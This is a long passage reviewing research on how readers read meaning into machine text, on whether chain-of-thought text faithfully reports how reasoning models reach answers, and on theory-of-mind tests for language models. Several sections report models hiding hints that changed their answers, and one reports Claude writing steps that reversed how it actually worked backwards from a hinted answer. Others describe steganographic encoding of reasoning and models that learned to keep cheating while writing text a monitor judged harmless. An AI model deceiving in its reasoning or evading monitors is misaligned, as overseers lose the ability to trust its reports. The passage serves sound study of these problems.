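In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which showed how little a program needs to contribute to a conversation. ELIZA replied to typed messages by following a script of keywords, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Each keyword had patterns and reply templates. One pattern was "you", followed by anything, followed by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA picked out "hate" and placed it in the template "What makes you think I … you?" It would have processed "It seems that you zib me" in the same way. ELIZA shows that rules with variables can ignore content without performing deduction, since its rules rearranged sentences without regard to what followed from them.

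In a conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come here. ELIZA changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", printed the sentence back and stored it. Later, in answer to a question about her father, she typed only "Bullies". When the script had no rule for a word, as here, ELIZA could reuse a stored sentence. It asked whether this had "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

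The question seems perceptive because readers themselves supply the link between her father, her boyfriend and bullying. The program would have printed the same question if she had typed "Sunshine" at that point, since it did not use her word to choose the question.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about things that everyone knows. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption. The tendency is now called the "ELIZA effect", which Douglas Hofstadter, quoted by Videla, defined as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words strung together by computers.

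### Random sentences that sound profound

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues used sentences that, unlike ELIZA's replies, did not reuse anything from a conversation. Websites had generated them by randomly combining fashionable spiritual and scientific words in grammatical order, as in "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." About 280 students rated ten of them from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound").

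The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and roughly a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. In later experiments, people rated mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" much lower, so they were not just choosing the middle of the scale. People who did better on reasoning tests tended to find the random sentences less profound.

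No person or program had an idea to express in these sentences, so any profundity the students found in them was their own contribution. The task may have encouraged them, because people asked to judge how profound a sentence is have reason to think it means something, much as participants in the Linda problem had reason to think that every detail mattered. People had also chosen the vocabulary because it sounded impressive. A rating of "somewhat profound" does not show that a student had worked out any particular meaning.

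### GPT-2, skimmed and read closely

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a selection of its best samples, including a news report about unicorns and a scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. The blogger Sarah Constantin found that they looked completely normal when she skimmed them, but many made no sense when she read them closely. The unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. In the fantasy scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. In a report on John F. Kennedy's brain, researchers took samples of it from his upper chest.

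One sample resembled an announcement from OpenAI. It described a step towards systems that need no training data for specific tasks, then continued with "That is" and a sentence about a system with no explicit rules for producing text. "That is" normally signals a restatement, but the two sentences make different claims. The sample was worded like an argument, and a reader who trusts that wording supplies the missing connection between the claims.

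Constantin observed that her attention depended on the subject. She noticed the absurdities in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but a passage about video games seemed unobjectionable because she didn't care about them. She also knew people who could find nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person if readers were not concentrating.

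A commenter on her post suggested an explanation kinder to readers. People often overlook a repeated "the" because they correct it without noticing. The commenter proposed that they correct meaning in the same way, so someone who skims a contradictory text comes away with a more consistent picture than the text describes. Another reader reported doing roughly this and blaming the nonsense on a sloppy writer.

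The suggestion fits Kintsch's model, in which integration suppresses whatever is inconsistent with the rest of the text. It also agrees with a finding reviewed by Richter and Singer (2017) that readers often fail to revise their understanding of a text when they should. But readers who missed the contradiction may have repaired the text by turning four horns into one, or they may never have taken in the number. Constantin and her commenters had only their own impressions, and several of them asked for measurements. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask readers afterwards how many horns the unicorns had.

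Current models rarely contradict themselves this openly within a few sentences, which makes their errors harder to find by reading. One example is Gemini's fluent but mistaken "steady growth" in the sports article.

### Who passes for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how people judge such text in conversation. They ran a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The participants were 284 students and online workers. In each game, the judge wrote to both at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The researchers excluded some games and analysed the remaining 1,023.

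Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona describing a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and writes very short messages. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges could recognize a weak program.

| Program | Share of games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
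| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses a list of keywords, did as well as GPT-4o in a Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier online test, in which ELIZA passed in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%.

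Judges correctly told ELIZA from the person in 77% of games, where guessing would give 50%. Many of those who mistook ELIZA for the human did so because they expected an AI system to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA was neither. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." In another game, the judge chose ELIZA because the real person seemed too hostile to be human. Both judges treated rudeness as evidence but drew opposite conclusions from it. ELIZA had no representation of politeness, so its rudeness was also something the judges had read into its replies.

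Judges can also give too little credit. In the 2023 test, people passed as human in only 66% of games.

Judges in 2025 made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by the style of the writing. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness did not know something. The test therefore measures how human a program seems, as Jones and Bergen emphasize. It provides almost no information about whether the program can draw a conclusion from premises.

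The persona doubled GPT-4.5's share, from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen call it "a distinction without a difference" whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the model and prompt together can deceive someone. But the distinction is essential for finding out where the social skill came from, because people worked out which character would be convincing and the model then played it. The model still contributed, since ELIZA could not have used the same description.

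### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues drew a general conclusion from the reader's role in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that the coherence of a language model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". Their argument has three premises:

1. People understand a text by working out what its author knows, intends and takes for granted.
2. A language model has no intentions and no model of the world or of its reader, because it has learned only how pieces of text go together.
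3. If the source of a text has nothing to convey, any meaning that a reader finds in it comes from the reader.

It follows that the meaning in a model's text comes from its readers.

Bender and Alexander Koller had defended the second premise a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU*, with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one of the speakers, B, will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

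This works for small talk. When the other islander, A, sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are and cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A made sense of them.

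Psychologists' work on bridging is good evidence for the first premise, but the octopus thought experiment is less convincing support for the second. The octopus has read only the chat of two people, while a language model's training text includes manuals, adventure stories and advice on bears. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, which produced useless continuations, but a current chatbot can produce sensible advice. They could answer that writers who knew about bears supplied that advice. This would explain a copied answer but not one that combined several facts for a new situation, and the thought experiment cannot show which kind of answer a given model produces.

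Evidence from inside models also counts against part of the premise. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer, so the model had learned some relations between places as well as between words. The translations of passages in nonsense words also support this conclusion. Rewards for correct answers also give reasoning models information beyond the patterns in text. None of this gives a model an intention to communicate, and Bender and Koller defined meaning in terms of such intentions.

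But an inference does not need an intention to communicate. A theorem-proving program has no such intention, yet if it finds a new proof, the steps come from the program, not the reader. The reader may supply an interpretation, for example that the symbols stand for numbers. The third premise is therefore plausible when applied to what a speaker means by a remark, but false when applied to whether a conclusion follows from premises.

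Another, simpler objection is that even if readers add something to a text, its source may have contributed something too. Readers also fill gaps in human writing, and Clark and Haviland's experiments used sentences that people had written. If needing readers to fill a gap meant that the author had not reasoned at all, a mathematician who skipped an easy step would not have proved the theorem.

Defenders of the argument can reply that when a person wrote the text, the bridge a reader adds usually matches something the writer had in mind. Whoever wrote about Ana's keys probably did have a locked door in mind and could confirm it. The question about the boyfriend was produced from a stored sentence and a rule for unknown words. This difference is a good reason not to treat a feeling of coherence as evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't justify assuming that every program is like ELIZA, whose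 rules Weizenbaum wrote himself and could look up.

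## Whether a model's written steps show how it reached its answer

Nobody can look up the rule behind a reasoning model's answer. But the model writes a chain of thought before answering, and many people treat that text as a record of how it reached the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers rely on this assumption for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

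### Four properties of a chain of thought

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds 5 + 12 + 13 and answers 30 cm. This chain of thought may have any of four properties:

- It is valid if each step follows from the question and the steps before it.
- It helps accuracy if the model solves more problems like this one when it writes out steps than when it answers immediately.
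- It causes the answer if different steps would have led to a different answer.
- It is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the answer.

Suppose the prompt also contains the line "Answer key: 30 cm", and the model would have copied this number whatever steps it had written. The steps are still valid, but they did not cause the answer, and they leave out the answer key, which did. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", which the model copies into its last step before answering 32. This invalid step causes the answer, but the chain of thought is unfaithful because it doesn't show that the line came from the prompt.

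A model's accuracy can improve without valid steps. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that writing filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve some problems they had failed without it. A model can also write an invalid step and still answer correctly. For example, it might give the third side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding the sides, without mentioning the change. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues documented this kind of error in 2025.

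Barez and colleagues say a faithful chain of thought must include all the important causes of the answer, but need not record every internal calculation. They also require the reasoning to be sound, although they accept that a model can reason badly. A chain of thought that accurately reported bad reasoning would fail that requirement, so it is clearer to judge validity and faithfulness separately.

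### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some of their prompts, the correct option in every worked example was in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose the option in that position for the new question too, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer.

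In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

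*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. The study counted a hint as influencing the model if the model chose that option with the hint and a different one without it. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was barely related to its number of parameters.

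Young's second method searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
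| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because they measure different things. A chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion but present the answer as independent work. The keyword search counts this as a mention, while a stricter judge may not.

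DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of what counts as mentioning a hint, and possible updates to the model. The higher scores therefore don't prove that newer models are more faithful. Both studies found that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer.

Keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A short final answer leaves out most of what came before it, so this gap can arise without suppression, though Young writes that models "systematically suppress" the information. People who see only the final answer, as users of many commercial products do, are still much less likely to learn about the hint.

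### Whether leaving out a hint makes the text unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests count incomplete texts as unfaithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, and any readable account has to leave some of them out. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), it classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting.

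They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for one model with one kind of hint. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint.

This shows that the text helped cause the answer, but not that the text is faithful. Suppose a professor recommends option C, and the model lists only considerations in favour of C and then chooses it. With a balanced list it might have chosen B, so the list helped cause the answer. But the text does not mention the professor's influence, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the model would have chosen C without the recommendation.

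The Anthropic team that traced the step from Dallas to Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8 and used that value to reach 4. From the model's internal activity, the team found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. The written steps reverse that order, so they are misleading as well as incomplete.

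Zaman and Srivastava have another argument, based on drawing many answers to the same question. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint, among those that end in the hinted answer. If a model generated n of these and c mention the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as a sign that a single text leaves out the hint for lack of space. But a model that mentions the hint in only one attempt out of ten would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. A user normally sees one attempt, and that model would leave out the hint nine times out of ten. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual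 markings, so by Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, those omissions look unfaithful.

They are right that an omission from a chain of thought does not prove that the rest of the text is false or had no effect. They say explicitly that they are not claiming all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not claim that all are useless, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

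### Which sentences depend on which

Even a chain of thought that causes the answer can mislead a reader about which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could find these parts. They defined dependence by deletion. Let q be the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the sentences before a target sentence sₜ, and M the model's next sentence. Then sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if and only if:

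M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

The team switched off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result. They did not delete the sentence just before the target, because the model would write it again. Another model rated how similar the old and new target sentences were, and the team used only clear cases, with ratings of at most 2 or at least 8 out of 10.

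One problem asked for James's weekly distance if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's chain of thought began with the six sentences summarized here. Letters mark the four possible answers:

1. (A) An opening remark that James is doing sprints
2. (B) A restatement of the numbers in the question, including the 60 metres
3. A reminder that the goal is the weekly total
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
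5. (D) A suggestion to start by looking at the parts of the problem
6. A repetition of how many sprints he does and how often

Participants had to choose the sentence whose deletion would change the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." They also saw the start of the sentence that would replace it, "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer is C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres.

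The study used 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, covering 15 easy GSM8K problems. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the participants did better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful. A scientific background, familiarity with AI and more time on a question made no significant difference.

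Agreement between participants was not a reliable guide either. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct for 40% of these questions. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the results section has 40%, which is 10 questions out of 25.)

### What the deletion test measures

The sprint example also shows two weaknesses in this definition of dependence. Deleting "let me break this down step by step" changed what the model wrote next, but it may have changed only the order or wording of the solution. The model would still have needed the 60 metres. Deleting B had no effect because the question also contains the 60 metres. When a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model needs the fact. To detect this, researchers would have to delete combinations of sentences, and 20 sentences have more than a million combinations.

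In another example, a model correctly worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants thought the question depended on an earlier calculation. A reader could hardly have guessed the real dependence, and it reveals little about how the model calculated the price.

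The low scores therefore do not prove that the calculations in these texts were only for show, but odd questions do not fully explain the scores either. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep," but most participants chose the sentence that gave the ratio of 4. They could have seen that the sentence just before the target repeated this ratio, but they overlooked it.

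Readers also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). The score for Qwen3-32B is below chance, so something in its texts led readers towards the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate the models' texts instead of taking them at face value. Their evidence supports this advice, at least for anyone who wants to know why a particular sentence is there.

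### Training on irrelevant steps

If a model benefits from the meaning of the steps, training it on irrelevant steps should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*, a study from Kambhampati's group, using mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes and their solutions. Some training sets also included traces, which are written records of how the search program A* found each path.

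A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest estimated total path length:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the number of rows plus the number of columns from the cell to the goal. A cell 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has f = g + h = 4 + 5 = 9. Each line of the trace gives a cell and its two numbers, so another program can check every step, which is impossible with most chains of thought in ordinary English.

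The set-up came from *Beyond A\** (2024), which found that traces helped most when training data was scarce. The new study added a "swapped" training set, which paired each maze with its own correct solution but a different maze's trace. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model more than 20 times as large, on 50,000 mazes. The table gives the share of mazes each model solved.

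| Trained on | Small model, familiar type of maze | Small model, mazes with longer corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar type of maze | Qwen3-8B, mazes with longer corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces and solutions | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

For the small models, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, although none of the traces these models wrote was valid for its maze. On a second family of mazes, which looked more like caves, the swapped version did much better than the correct one, with 89.1% accuracy against 56.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised the accuracy of the model with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

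It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped. One possible reason is that extra tokens, whatever they mean, give a network more computation before it answers. Kambhampati's group suggests in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data. In a smaller experiment, training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone, which fits this suggestion.

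The results for Qwen3-8B are much less striking. Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the others because the version trained on swapped traces did far better than the model before fine-tuning. But the version trained only on solutions beat it on four of the five maze types, so the irrelevant traces seem to have added nothing. Training on correct traces gave the best results on four of the five types. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen mazes before, which would complicate any comparison.

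Experiments with the small models prove that intermediate text can raise accuracy without being valid or faithful. They cannot show that the same happens in a large model trained on human explanations, because the small models learned from swapped traces to write text unrelated to the problem. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced an equation in the middle of a solution, their equation solver often went on to solve the new one, so the meaning of the steps clearly mattered in that model.

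### The argument from hard problems

Barez and colleagues argue that the design of transformers makes a chain of thought unlikely to be faithful to the model's computation. Several internal routes can lead to the same answer, while a chain of thought usually describes only one. If a model can recall that √144 is 12, calculate it or recognize it from similar problems, deleting "12 × 12 = 144" from its steps may not change the answer. The paper also cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route inside the model estimated the sum from similar pairs of numbers, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. This is a convincing example of an incorrect explanation, but the model gave it after answering, so it is weaker evidence about steps written before an answer.

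Scott Emmons and colleagues are among those who reply that the written steps have to matter on difficult problems. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some problems need more steps in sequence than a model can carry out in one pass through its layers.
2. If a model solves such a problem, it must pass some intermediate results on through the text.
3. A reader of the text can therefore see part of the computation.

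The first two claims are sound as long as the model has not memorized the answer and cannot use a shortcut. A model that tracks five cups through a hundred shuffles has to record their order somewhere. The third claim also assumes that the ordinary meaning of the text conveys the results. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that a model can instead encode steps in its choice of words in a way that readers cannot interpret.

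Models trained on human writing are unlikely to develop such a code unless training rewards it. But training can make their written steps less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model's chain of thought could reveal when it was cheating on a task. When they also rewarded models for chains of thought that a monitor judged harmless, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

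Much of the evidence against chains of thought comes from problems where the model least needs the steps. The models in Levy and colleagues' study solved every problem they were given, and √144 needs no working. The argument from hard problems does not cover these cases, so the failures found there do not refute it. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may contribute more to the answer on some complex tasks, and recommend testing this task by task.

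### What a reader can infer from the text

A reader can check whether the argument in a chain of thought is valid just by reading it carefully. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it, and if every line is correct, the theorem is true. Faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

A mention of an answer key or a plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, even if the model often leaves such things out. The absence of a mention is worth much less. Suppose that a hint determines 30% of a model's answers, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it mentions 70% of the hints that did, the chance that a hint determined an answer when the text mentions none is:

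(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11

If the model mentions only 25% of them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, finding no mention lowers the chance just slightly, from 30% to about 24%.

The length of a model's written steps is not a reliable sign of careful work or of a difficult problem. When Kambhampati's group gave one of its small maze models 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, the model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The grids were trivial to solve but unlike those in its training data. The word "wait" shows that a model noticed a mistake only if the steps that follow correct one.

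To test whether an answer depended on a step, someone has to change that step and let the model continue. In the triangle problem, they could replace "the third side is 13 cm" with "14 cm". If the answer becomes 31, the model used the number in the text. If it stays at 30, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have checked the 14 against the other two sides and found it wrong.

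## Social reasoning: inferring what other people believe and want

Social reasoning means inferring what someone believes, wants or will do from what they have seen, said and done. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, a term from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. We can test social reasoning by changing what someone has seen, because that should change what they believe.

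Observers usually have to infer beliefs and wants together. If Ana walks past the café next door to one ten minutes away, she may prefer the distant café, or she may not know about the near one. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the classic account of how people do this. On that account, people have a theory of how mental states lead to actions, and they run it in reverse. In terms of probability:

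P(mental state | action) = P(action | mental state) × P(mental state) / P(action)

Suppose Ana knows about the café next door and a more distant one, and a neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that she prefers the distant one. He would expect her to take the long walk 90% of the time if she preferred the distant café, and 5% of the time if she didn't. Seeing her take it raises his estimate from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035) ≈ 89%. If she had never noticed the café next door, he could infer almost nothing about her preference from the same walk.

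### Sally, Anne and the ball

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she last saw it there.

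The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the ball is. According to *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), psychologists broadly agree that three-year-olds systematically fail such tasks but dispute much else about how theory of mind develops.

A language model could arrive at "basket" by tracking who saw what. It could also have learned from many retellings that the answer is always the first hiding place. Or it could match Sally's name in the question to the sentence where she puts the ball in the basket. The question is also a hint, since people rarely ask where someone will look for a thing unless she might look in the wrong place.

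Two changes to the story help to separate these methods:

| Version | Tracks who saw what | Names the first hiding place | Names the place where that character put the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally watches the move through a window | box | basket | basket |
| The question is about Anne | box | basket | box |

A model that has only learned the usual ending fails both altered versions. One that matches names to places still gets the question about Anne right, so asking only that question would not reveal the shortcut. Hu and colleagues point out another shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

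### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026). His final paper, published in 2024, compared the results of 11 models with earlier results from children. To prevent memorization, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people.

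In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" as what she finds when she opens it. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

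Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to false-belief stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 mostly answered as if the character still held it.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
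| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | 97% |
| Mark tells John by phone that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures are for questions about what a character thinks or believes. When Ullman asked what Sam loved to eat, given that he was delighted to find the transparent bag, the model gave the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure here too, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" was the most likely answer, at 53%. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was therefore weak evidence of either success or failure.

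Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. A machine that gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument is convincing when the altered story needs only the same inference as before, as the question about Mark does, but less so when the change adds a different kind of difficulty. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. Such a model might still track beliefs correctly if the story stated what each character could see.

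Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested models on a wider range of social tasks and also found that they failed on altered examples. They attributed the models' earlier successes to shallow heuristics. In one of their stories, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label because the drive contains audio. Hu and colleagues object that "confusingly" leads a reader to expect a confused character. The boss's remark should still be enough to give the right answer, but the earlier wording suggests the wrong one.

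*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognizing false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* notes that people and models both scored near the maximum on the standard false-belief task, so the task no longer separated them. People also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, but still did much better than the models.

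The most instructive result concerned faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. For example, Ana tells Ben that the cake is awful, not knowing that he baked it. LLaMA2 scored higher than people on this test, and GPT-4 scored poorly. Strachan's team then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that both scores were misleading. LLaMA2 seems to have had a bias towards answering that speakers were ignorant, which is the correct answer for every faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to state a conclusion.

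### Newer models and newly written stories

The results from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, since people no longer judge what models can do by GPT-3.5. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the originals might be in the models' training text. For example, they replaced the popcorn with a box labelled "nike shoes" that contained toys.

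The models passed most of these tests. They nearly always answered correctly when a story included a trusted friend's testimony or a character who could not read. Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 questions when it wrote a chain of thought first, but on only 4 when it did not. Some of the half marks it received without a chain of thought were generous. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and writes the misleading label. Claude answered that he believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it replied that they were right to question this and changed its answer to toys. Claude treated a request for an explanation as a sign of a mistake, so the researchers may have supplied part of the correction by asking.

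There were two alterations that no model fully passed. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answers are the aquarium and the suitcase, because Adu can see the flower when he comes in. In its written reasoning on the suitcase story, Claude listed the events correctly but called the story a classic false-belief task and answered "chest".

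That looks like pattern matching to the familiar ending. De Haan and colleagues instead suggest that the stories require picturing the room, which is harder from text. The answer key may also be too strict. Ullman's version of the "on" story says that John looks around the room, but the new version does not. The new version also asks where Adu "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't spotted it yet. The researchers did not test people on the stories, so it is unknown how many would answer "chest".

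The same paper reprints results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) that provide stronger evidence of a learned habit. Their test also included true-belief questions, in which the character's belief is correct. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
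|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
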